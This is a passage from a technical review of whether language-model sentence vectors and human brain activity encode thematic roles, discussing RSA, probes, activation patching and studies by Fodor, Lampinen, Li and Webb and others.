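SentBERT improved greatly when its further training included adversarial examples. After training on a random part of STS3k, it had a correlation of between 0.8 and 0.85 with the remaining ratings. After training on the ordinary pairs alone, it reached only about 0.4 on the adversarial ones. Fodor and colleagues conclude that the transformers' sentence vectors don't readily generalise to new kinds of sentence. The result from training on a random part of STS3k shows that such vectors can reflect structure, but it doesn't show that they already contained that information, because the training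 adjusted the whole network.

### What ordinary sentences show about the brain

Many studies have found that vectors from language models can predict brain activity during reading. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) investigated which properties of a sentence make this possible. They used existing brain recordings of 10 people reading 627 sentences on a wide range of topics, and represented each sentence by the hidden state of its closing full stop in the largest version of GPT-2.

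Their main method was regression, not RSA. For each voxel in the language network (the brain areas that respond selectively to language), they used 80% of the sentences to fit a linear model that predicts the voxel's response from GPT-2's vectors. They then measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses on the other 20%.

To find out what the prediction relied on, they altered the sentences given to GPT-2 but kept the brain recordings of the original sentences. The 16 alterations scrambled the word order, deleted certain kinds of word or substituted a different sentence. If removing some kind of information barely lowered the score, the prediction didn't depend much on it.

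Kauf and colleagues conclude that the match comes mainly from the meanings of words, especially content words, and not from word order or function words. Altered sentences might have lowered the score because the regression had been fitted only on unaltered ones. When Kauf and colleagues fitted it on altered sentences too, the pattern across alterations was largely the same.

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, cite an analysis by Hadidi and colleagues (2025) in which a combination of word vectors that ignore context and the rate at which words appeared accounted for most of the variance in brain activity that transformers could explain. They also cite studies in which even untrained transformers predicted brain activity well.

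These findings leave open whether the brain's response contains little information about structure or whether the sentences couldn't reveal it. A scrambled sentence about beekeepers and pollen still has a recognisable topic, and few other sentences in the set use the same words, so a prediction can do well by identifying the topic. To test for structure, researchers need recordings of people reading sentences that share their words but differ in who did what.

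### One hundred and eight sentences in a scanner

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki made such recordings. The journal *eLife* published their study as a preprint with peer reviews in October 2025 and a revised version in May 2026.

The researchers wrote 108 sentences in six blocks of 18. Each block starts from a base sentence, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". The other sentences in the block add modifiers, replace words or swap the participants, so that, for example, the director brings the cameraman to the equipment. Sentences in the same block share many words. The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs, of which 918 are within a block.

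Thirty people read each sentence four times in a 7-tesla MRI scanner, with occasional questions to check that they were paying attention. The researchers used RSA to compare each person's brain activity with four kinds of model:

- **Averaged word vectors**, which ignore word order.
- **Transformers**, represented by the average result for five models, including SentBERT, DefSent and OpenAI's.
- **Meaning graphs**, in a format called Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which link a verb to its participants. Two graphs are similar if they have many connections in common.
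- **The hybrid**, with GPT-4 labelling the roles this time.

They used Spearman partial correlations to control for the difference in length between the two sentences of a pair.

Over all 5,778 pairs, every model had a positive correlation with activity in the language network, and the models differed little. The correlations for averaged word vectors and transformers differed by only 0.001, and those for transformers and the hybrid by 0.009. The correlation for the meaning graphs was somewhat higher, 0.043 above the hybrid's. Most of these pairs come from different blocks, so a model can do fairly well based only on differences in the words the sentences use.

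The results within blocks are very different. The table also includes correlations with similarity ratings that 486 other people gave the same sentences.

| Model | Brain activity, within blocks | Human ratings, within blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Meaning graphs | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The choice of pairs also changes which model best matches the human ratings. Over all pairs, transformers matched best, with a correlation of 0.568, and the hybrid scored about 0.09 lower. Within blocks, the hybrid scored slightly higher than the transformers. The paper gives the difference as 0.045, but the two correlations differ by 0.059.

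Zero is again the wrong baseline for the brain correlations, because a model that records only words gets −0.204. The transformers' negative correlation is therefore not in itself evidence of a poor match, although Fodor and colleagues treat it that way. The transformers cover more than half of the distance from −0.204 to the hybrid's 0.070, and about three quarters of the corresponding distance for the ratings. Their vectors reflect sentence structure to some extent, but less than the hybrid's do.

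DefSent was the only transformer without a negative brain correlation, and it also did best of the transformers on the adversarial pairs of STS3k. Because individual transformers differ, it is risky to generalise from their average to the whole class.

The results also do not show that the brain tracks roles in particular. Every sentence is active, so a model with one vector for the subject and one for the object might do as well as the hybrid.

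### Asking GPT-4 for the ratings

At a reviewer's suggestion, Fodor and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate all 5,778 pairs, one at a time, with almost the same instructions as the human raters. Its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.616 over all pairs and 0.838 within blocks, higher than any other method in the study.

This is good evidence that a language model can take structure into account when the task requires it. The comparison also avoids the mismatch that Denning and colleagues acknowledged, because GPT-4 did the same task as the people.

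But GPT-4 is not one of the five transformers whose vectors performed worse, so we can't conclude that the same model judges meaning well and has similarity scores dominated by shared words. Researchers can't test GPT-4's vectors because OpenAI hasn't released its hidden states.

The hybrid's advantage depends on knowing who did what, and GPT-4, itself a transformer, supplied that information, which complicates the contrast between transformers and structured models. The result is better evidence about how to compare two sentences once their roles are known than about whether transformers can identify those roles.

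Human ratings depend on the instructions. Fodor and colleagues told people to consider both the meanings of the individual words and the overall idea. Their similarity ratings for swapped pairs were lower than the transformers' scores but higher than the hybrid's. If told to judge only the event and ignore the words, people might have rated these pairs even lower, which would have made the transformers look worse. Human ratings can show how far a model departs from people on a particular task, but they don't establish one correct balance between words and roles.

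### Llama 3, sentence length and the look of the text

Fodor and colleagues also computed the brain correlation at each layer of Llama 3. Layers 0 and 1 had large negative correlations, as averaged word vectors did. Layers 2 and 3 had slightly positive correlations, close to the hybrid's. From layer 4 onwards, the correlations were moderately negative and stayed nearly constant within blocks.

It is more likely that the early layers partly reflect sentence length than that brain-like sentence structure appears at layer 2 and is gone by layer 4. Longer sentences take up more space on the screen, so their length affects activity in the visual cortex. When Fodor and colleagues controlled for the similarity of responses in early visual areas, Llama 3's correlations over all pairs fell well below the hybrid's, and the best layer moved from about layer 2 to about layer 28.

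Sentence length was another problem because pairs of long sentences produced similar brain activity whatever they were about, in the language network and frontal areas as well as in the visual cortex. Controlling for the difference in length doesn't remove this effect, because two long sentences can differ in length as little as two short ones. Fodor and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis controlling for the length of the shorter sentence in each pair, and the main results were qualitatively similar.

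One reviewer was still concerned that the results might reflect vision, because the meaning graphs matched the visual cortex better than any other region. The researchers replied that controlling for visual activity lowered the correlations of the transformers much more than those of the hybrid and the graphs. The four kinds of model kept the same pattern within blocks. This makes a purely visual explanation less likely. The control may also remove some information about meaning, since activity in visual and semantic areas is partly correlated.

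### How much can the brain data show?

The hybrid's brain correlation is only 0.070, which when squared means that it accounts for about half of one per cent of the variance in the ranked similarities within blocks. Noise in the recordings must lower the correlation considerably, and averaging the similarity tables across readers before computing the correlation gave larger values. A reviewer suggested comparing every result with the similarities that the design of the sentences predicts, to help establish an upper bound. The researchers declined because the design was not meant to specify exactly how similar two sentences are.

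Although the correlations are small, the hybrid's lead over the transformers was consistent across the 30 readers (*t* = 8.15). This test treats only the readers as a sample. The researchers had planned to resample the sentences too, but decided against it because they had constructed them by hand rather than drawing them at random. The results should therefore hold for new readers of the same 108 sentences, but it is less certain that they would hold for new sentences, especially since the 108 come from only six base sentences.

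The reviews of *When word order matters* raise several other objections:

| Reviewers' point | Authors' reply |
|---|---|
| The sentences don't fully control for words. Pairs that differ in one respect, such as "the boy kicked the ball" and "the ball kicked the boy", would be cleaner. | They wanted more natural sentences that vary in several ways, so that they could compare many kinds of change at once. |
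| A low correlation doesn't show that transformers lack information about structure. | They agree, and claim only that the vectors are arranged differently from brain activity. |
| Transformers do best over all pairs and match human ratings well. | They designed the study around the pairs within blocks and registered their prediction for those pairs in advance. |
| The models use different similarity measures, which can change the result. | This is mostly unavoidable, and each result applies to a model together with its measure. |
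| A separate analysis of the swapped pairs would show how much they contribute. | The comparison between kinds of pair is what matters, and a separate analysis would leave too few pairs. |

The choice of similarity measure is an especially serious concern, because the same AMR graphs did much worse with a second measure, called WWLK. Another hybrid, which took its roles from those graphs, also had a low correlation with the brain data, although it matched the adversarial ratings in STS3k almost as well as the main hybrid did. Fodor and colleagues attribute the low correlation to its crude way of extracting roles. Whatever the cause, representing structure explicitly isn't enough to match the brain data.

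Both sides are partly right about the swapped pairs. Analyzing only those pairs would leave out the contrast with pairs that keep their roles. But the correlation within blocks combines pairs with exchanged participants, added modifiers and replaced words, so it doesn't show how much each kind of change contributes. A regression of brain similarity on the kind of change, with word overlap and length as further predictors, would estimate each contribution without discarding any pairs.

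The most puzzling result is that the human ratings barely correlated with the brain data within blocks. The ratings were reliable, with a correlation of 0.954 between two halves of the raters after a standard correction. Fodor and colleagues suggest the tasks were too different. The raters compared many closely related pairs and were told to consider the words, while the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time.

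This weakens the case that the hybrid matches the brain because it captures meaning. The hybrid agreed well with the ratings, but if the ratings are unrelated to the brain data, its correlation with the brain must come from something the ratings don't predict. The hybrid and the brain may both respond to which roles a sentence contains, whatever fills them. The scanner study's version of the hybrid gives a similarity of zero for any role that appears in only one of the two sentences, so adding a time or a place to just one of them lowers the score. Fodor and colleagues suggest that long sentences may produce similar brain activity partly because they contain similar sets of roles. The control for the shorter sentence's length counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since two sentences of the same length can contain different roles.

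## What follows when word overlap outweighs role

Replacing a sentence's words with near-synonyms changed its vector more than exchanging its agent and patient did, in all four models that Denning and colleagues tested. It is tempting to conclude that the models don't know who did what to whom. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. Shared words explain more of the distances between vectors than shared roles do.
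2. Whatever explains most of the distances is what the model mainly represents.
3. A model doesn't use information that it doesn't mainly represent.

The first premise is well supported in the models researchers have tested. The other two are much weaker, and the conclusion depends on all three.

Denning and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion. They find that language models can extract roles, but that roles influence the models' representations less than they influence human judgements. Their predictions are less careful. They write that if a model fails to represent the meaning of events, similarities should "only / mostly" reflect shared structure. "Only" would mean that roles have no effect on the similarities, while "mostly" would mean that roles have some effect, which the model may or may not use.

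### Dominance depends partly on the sentences

How much of the variation in distance words explain depends on the set of sentences as well as on the model. In the worked example, roles explained only another 1.3% of the variation once the regression included words. If the example had ten wordings of the event instead of two, and the distances were still 0.05 when only the roles differ, 0.40 when only the words differ and 0.45 when both do, there would be 190 pairs and roles would explain another 7.8%.

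The model is unchanged, and reversing the roles still adds 0.05 to the distance. The share rises because only 10 of the 190 pairs use the same words, so word overlap varies less. The regression weights would be 0.40 and 0.05 in both cases, so they are a better basis for the claim that words outweigh roles.

### Variance and importance

The average squared Euclidean distance between items is twice the total variance of their vectors, so a property that explains most of the distances also accounts for most of the variance. The second premise assumes that the model mainly represents this property.

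Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give a counterexample from experiments that first appeared in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained a small network to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of 0s and 1s. One answer was a simple linear function of the inputs, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network learned to answer both questions perfectly on new inputs, and it computed both answers in the same way, with a linear classifier on its last hidden layer. Yet the linear answer explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the nonlinear one only about 5%.

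RSA gave a misleading picture of these networks. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Even the networks trained only on the hard question didn't look particularly similar to one another, although they all computed the same thing.

Part of the cause is that networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that aren't linear transformations of one another, which spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions. The researchers report similar biases in transformers, and for features that differ in how common they are in the training data.

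Thematic roles resemble the hard feature in several ways. A word's embedding identifies the word before the first layer, but not its role. In a set of active and passive sentences about a lawyer and an author, the lawyer is the agent if the sentence is active and mentions the lawyer first, or passive and mentions the lawyer second. This is an "exclusive or" of noun order and voice, a standard example of a nonlinear function. If the set is balanced, neither noun order nor voice alone gives any information about who the agent is. So we might expect roles to take up little variance even in a model that relied on them heavily. The experiments don't show that this is why words dominate in language models, which are far larger and learn from text in which noun order alone usually gives the right answer.

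The phrase "mainly represents" has two possible meanings in the argument. If it means "devotes the most variance to", the second premise is true by definition, but the third is false of this network, which used a feature with 5% of the variance as reliably as one with ten times as much. If it means "relies on most", the third premise is more plausible, but the second no longer follows from distances.

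### How a cosine of 0.96 can hide a complete record of roles

A short calculation shows how little room role information needs. Suppose the vectors for "the lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" share a word part *w*, and differ only in the sign of a role part *v* at right angles to it. The vectors are $w + v$ and $w - v$. If *v* holds a fraction *f* of the squared length, then

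$$\cos(w + v, \, w - v) = \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 - \lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2} = (1 - f) - f = 1 - 2f$$

With *f* = 0.02, the cosine is 0.96. But the dot product with *v* is positive for the first sentence and negative for the second, so a linear readout can always separate them.

We can write any two vectors of equal length in this form by taking *w* as half their sum and *v* as half their difference. But we can't assume that *v* records roles, because it contains everything that differs between the two vectors, including noun order.

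The formula Zhang and McCoy proposed for sentence vectors also fits this pattern. Under the simplifying assumptions used earlier, *v* is half the difference between the vectors for "lawyer" and "author", multiplied by the difference between the subject and object vectors. If the subject and object vectors have a cosine of *c*, the role part holds a fraction $f = (1 - c)/3$ of the squared length, so *f* = 0.02 corresponds to *c* = 0.94. The direction of *v* depends on the two nouns, so a readout that detects whether the lawyer or the author is the subject may not work for a nurse and a pilot.

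A transformer can use a small part of the vector in much the same way as a readout can. Attention heads and feed-forward networks begin by multiplying the hidden state by a learned weight matrix, which can enlarge some directions and shrink others. When *f* is 0.02, the word part is seven times as long as the role part. Weights that enlarge the role part sevenfold relative to the word part would make the two parts equally long, and the cosine between the two sentences would drop from 0.96 to 0. RSA on the hidden state wouldn't reveal this, because it measures distances before the multiplication.

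### Noise and unfamiliar constructions

The perfect readout depends on there being no noise. Since a sentence's vector doesn't normally vary from run to run, the relevant noise comes from other differences between sentences, such as their words and topics, that happen to affect the readout. If these add normally distributed variation with standard deviation σ along the direction of *v*, the readout's accuracy is

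$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left( \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\sigma} \right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take the vector's total squared length as 1, so that *v* has length 0.141, and suppose the other differences have a total variance of 0.98.

| Where the other variation lies | σ along *v* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| spread evenly over 4,096 directions | 0.015 | almost 100% |
| confined to 49 directions, including that of *v* | 0.141 | 84% |

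The cosine between the role-reversed sentences is 0.96 in both rows, so it can't show how easily a readout or the model's next layer could recover the roles from a new sentence.

A readout also has to be learned from examples, and with this many units it can easily overfit them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can reproduce any labelling of up to 4,097 sentences, even a random one, unless their vectors happen to be affinely dependent. Perfect separation of the training sentences is therefore no evidence that the vectors contain roles, so the readout has to be tested on new sentences.

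It should also use new constructions. Suppose a readout is trained on active sentences, and the role part of the vectors for passive sentences has a cosine of *a* with the role part for active ones. The readout's average output on passives is then *a* times its average output on actives. At the noise level that gave 84%, accuracy on passives would be 69% if *a* is 0.5, 50% if it is 0 and 31% if it is −0.5. If the vectors encoded only noun order, *a* would be −1, and without noise the readout would be wrong about every passive.

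This could explain why the classifiers that Denning and colleagues tested on unseen structures scored unevenly. Their scores are good evidence against a single direction that means the same thing in every construction, but weaker evidence against role information that takes a different form in each.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, provide an unusually clean example of a readout that has two possible interpretations until researchers test it under new conditions. They trained a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. After the example "cup lamp cup", which follows an ABA pattern, the correct completion of "star book" is "star". After "cup lamp lamp", which follows ABB, it is "book". The first token fills slot A under both rules but is the right answer only under ABA.

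The probes were trained on prompts that followed one rule and tested on prompts that followed the other. On prompts that followed the training rule, a probe that detected the slot would give the same results as one that detected the right answer. On the other rule, probes from the first five of the 12 layers identified the slot with 100% accuracy and the right answer with 0%. Probes from the last five layers did the opposite.

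### Similarity inside single attention heads

A hidden state is the sum of many components' outputs, so information that has little effect on the total can still dominate the output of one component. The BERT attention head that follows the agent is an example. Two studies have applied RSA to the outputs of individual heads, using the same kind of crossed design that separates words from roles in sentences.

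In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B two complete patterns and an incomplete third, all following either ABA or ABB. The model completed the third correctly 95% of the time. Because they chose the tokens at random, it couldn't rely on associations between particular words.

For the RSA, they made four prompts from each of 40 sets of tokens, so that the same token filled slot A in some prompts and slot B in others. One hypothesis table predicted high similarity whenever two prompts involved the same slot, and the other predicted it whenever they involved the same token. They applied both to three groups of heads:

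| Heads | What they do, according to Yang and colleagues | What similarity mainly follows |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers | work out which slot a token fills from whether it repeats | slot, with some trace of the token |
| Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers | predict which slot comes next | slot, with some trace of the token |
| Retrieval heads, in later layers | find the token that fills the predicted slot | token |

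The same model therefore contains some heads where similarity depends mostly on word identity and others where word identity matters little. An RSA score for the full hidden state would combine the outputs of both kinds of head with everything else the layers have added to that state.

Yang and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the model's answers and averaged the similarities over the ten strongest in each group, so the results describe those heads and don't show that such heads are common. The slots also aren't thematic roles, since they depend only on which tokens repeat and no event takes place. The study shows that a language model can represent a position in a structure largely separately from the word that fills it, but not that the model does this for agents and patients.

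Li and Webb found similar heads in their small transformer. These heads produced similar outputs whenever two prompts followed the same rule, regardless of the tokens. They also trained models on a task closer to tracking who did what. Given the input "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model should output Bob's attribute, "tall". Models can solve this by giving each person and the matching attribute a shared internal label, which Feng and Steinhardt (2024) call a binding ID.

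To separate the effect of binding from that of the words, Li and Webb presented 20 problems in two versions, with the queried pair first or second. In the heads that looked up the binding ID, similarity depended on the ID rather than the token. In the heads that retrieved the attribute, it depended on both. But one ID always belonged to the first pair and the other to the second, so these heads may only encode order. Noun order creates the same difficulty in active sentences.

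### Changing the slot and keeping the word

RSA and probes can show that information is present, but to find out whether a model uses it, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output. One common method is activation patching, which Zhang and McCoy used. It copies internal states from one run into another.

Yang and colleagues patched the outputs of single heads between prompts in which the same token filled different slots. Patching symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads shifted the model's answer towards the token it would have given if the slots had been exchanged. When they disabled heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled heads with small effects in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to lower the probability as much.

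Patching a whole hidden state is less informative, because the state contains the word as well as its role. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides an example, using prompts that mention one person's name twice. At one stage of training, replacing the hidden state at the second mention raised a model's average preference score by 0.953, to +0.200, which reversed the preference. According to the study, this result can't show whether the cause was the repetition, the identity of the name or some other feature of the state.

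Li and Webb found a way to change the slot and leave the word alone. They averaged the hidden state *z* at the third token of the example over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Because both averages involve the same words, the difference between them should reflect only the rule. They then changed the hidden state in a new ABA prompt:

$$z \leftarrow z - \bar{z}_{\text{ABA}} + \bar{z}_{\text{ABB}}$$

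They applied this at every layer and recorded the flip rate, the share of prompts where the model now gave the other rule's answer. With enough varied training data, the flip rate reached 100%.

They also trained models on data with a built-in shortcut, in which some tokens appeared only in slot A and others only in slot B. The table shows the two extremes for a vocabulary of 100 tokens.

| Training data | Accuracy on similar prompts | Flip rate |
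|---|---|---|
| any token can fill either slot | near 100% | 98% |
| each token always fills the same slot | near 100% | near 0% |

Both models perform equally well on familiar material, but the second has learned which tokens go in which slot. When Li and Webb reversed those assignments at test time, it could no longer solve the task. With a much larger vocabulary, models generalised well even when every token had a fixed slot, so this shortcut in the data doesn't always prevent a model from learning the rule.

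Reversible sentences do for language what the reversed assignments did in this experiment, because the nouns no longer give the roles away.

In the binding task, Li and Webb estimated the vector for each ID from half of the entities and swapped the IDs in prompts about the remaining half. The model then gave the other entity's attribute in 100% of cases. The rate fell to 44% when each token in the training data appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute.

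None of these experiments swaps the agent and patient of an event. Zhang and McCoy's patching experiment came closest in its materials, since it used active and passive sentences, but it replaced the subject with a different person and left the roles as they were. Their formula suggests how to make the swap. Subtracting $2v$ from $w + v$ gives $w - v$, so a researcher could compute *v* for any two nouns and apply the change to a sentence that mentions them. They also report that, in an exploratory test, the formula worked for combinations of word and position that they had left out when fitting it. But the formula describes subjects and objects, and a model could respond correctly to the swap in active sentences without representing agents at all, so the test would have to include passives.

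Causal experiments have limits too, as Lampinen and colleagues point out. Researchers usually use methods such as regression or clustering to choose what to change, so they may never test a feature with little variance. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other features that normally contribute to the behaviour and make one mechanism look like the only one. Li and Webb's intervention was strong because it changed every layer at once. A flip rate of 100% shows that the slot vector is enough to change the answer, but the model may normally use other information too.

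### The same score from different mechanisms

The argument also holds only if RSA scores indicate how a system works. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, tested this with image-recognition networks. They trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained three others on the same photographs, with one pixel added to each in a location that indicated its category. These three relied entirely on the pixel, and classified images perfectly when it was present but no better than chance when it was missing.

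The three networks differed only in where the pixels were. For one network, categories that the ordinary network represented as similar had pixels close together. On images containing the pixels, the RSA score between this network and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The scores were much lower when the pixel locations were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances or reversed them.

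So a network that relied on one pixel could match a network that relied on the objects, which Dujmović and colleagues call a mimic effect. They call the score's dependence on the test images a modulation effect. They found similar results when they replaced the ordinary network with recordings from macaque visual cortex. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* uses these findings to explain how networks can have high RSA scores, and often be praised as models of human vision, yet fail to account for most psychological experiments.

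Both effects matter for roles, because noun order can mimic roles in a set of active sentences, and a poor match with a role RDM may reflect the choice of sentences. Dujmović and colleagues warn that controlling for known confounds, as partial correlation does, may not be enough. They had to arrange their pixels deliberately, but they reply that natural categories often produce such coincidences, because cats and dogs are alike in shape, colour and texture. Unexpected confounds are less likely in sentences built from templates than in photographs, since the researcher knows every word that changes.

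Studies that compare whole networks disagree about how far similar representations imply similar behaviour. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* found that models with similar representations don't always make similar predictions, and that whether they did depended on which representation was compared. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that as the similarity between two representations approached 1, they became practically certain to support nearly the same accuracy.

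The findings are compatible if the guarantee holds only very close to 1, because a similarity of 0.96 still allows enough difference to encode roles completely. Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* found that representations with low similarity often supported nearly the same accuracy. A poor match with a role RDM or with brain activity is therefore not enough to show that a model lacks some ability.

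### When the distances are the product

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the roles could be recovered. A search engine based on text vectors typically ranks documents by their cosine similarity to the query, with no later layer to amplify the role information. If a search for "tenants who sued their landlord" gives a score of 0.96 to a document about a landlord who sued his tenants, and 0.90 to a paraphrase about renters and property owners, the wrong document comes first. The first premise is enough to support the criticism here, because the dominance of words is itself the failure. The same is true of automatic metrics such as BERTScore, which gave high scores to summaries that reused an article's words but changed the meaning.

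A system that represents roles weakly is easier to repair than one that doesn't represent them at all. Developers can train it to give roles more weight, as Fodor and colleagues did when they trained SentBERT on pairs in which shared words are misleading. But until the system is repaired, its users don't benefit from the weak role information.

Comparisons with people also depend on the size of the effect. Denning and colleagues argue that, if language models are good models of human language processing, roles should influence their representations about as strongly as they influence human judgements. By that standard, a role part with 2% of the squared length counts against the model even if a probe can read it perfectly. Defenders can reply that a judgement is the output of a task and a hidden state is not. This reply has some support, because GPT-4 succeeds when asked directly to rate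 sentence pairs.

Lampinen and colleagues warn against inferring importance from variance, but they accept that variance influences how large a disturbance must be to change the system's behaviour, and that it can bias what the system learns later. When *f* is 0.02, a disturbance of 14% of the vector's length is enough to erase the role part if it points in the right direction, whereas erasing the word part would take a disturbance of 99%. A model that stores roles in this way could use them reliably in familiar sentences and still lose them more easily than it loses the words.

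### Readable and unused, or used and unreadable

The third premise, that a model doesn't use what it doesn't mainly represent, is false as a general rule. But a successful probe doesn't refute the conclusion that a model doesn't use roles, because hidden states contain much that a model may never use. For example, Li and Subramani's probes learned random word labels, which the models can't have been using because the labels didn't exist until after training. A probe for agents could likewise succeed by combining information about the words, their order and the presence of "by" in a calculation that the model never performs.

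A system can also use information that no simple readout would find. Lampinen and colleagues describe homomorphic encryption, a method for computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each intermediate result is correct but unreadable without the key. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar constraints may push brains and networks towards simpler formats. Although this case is extreme, it means a failed probe can't prove that a model lacks role information.

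Lampinen and colleagues adopt a two-part test from the philosophy of neuroscience. Under this test, a pattern of activity represents something if researchers can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. For roles, the test separates the claim that a role can be decoded from the claim that the pattern affects behaviour, two claims that a single similarity score tends to conflate.

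| Claim about roles | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Absent** from a vector | The vector is identical in sentences with different roles. In a left-to-right model, this is true of the states for "the author" at the start of "the author saved the lawyer" and "the author was saved by the lawyer". | A low RSA score or a probe at chance, since another method might find the roles |
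| **Weak** in a vector | Exchanging the roles has a small effect on distance when words, grammar and noun order are held equal, by comparison with a stated standard such as the effect of changing the words | A low correlation with a role RDM, which may reflect the choice of sentences |
| **Readable** from a vector | A simple readout identifies the agent in constructions and with participants that it was not trained on, including passives | Perfect separation of the training sentences, or success on active sentences alone |
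| **Used** by the model | Changing the role information and leaving the words alone makes the model answer as if agent and patient had changed places, in passives as well as actives | Correct answers about ordinary text, an accurate probe, or a patch that replaces the whole hidden state |
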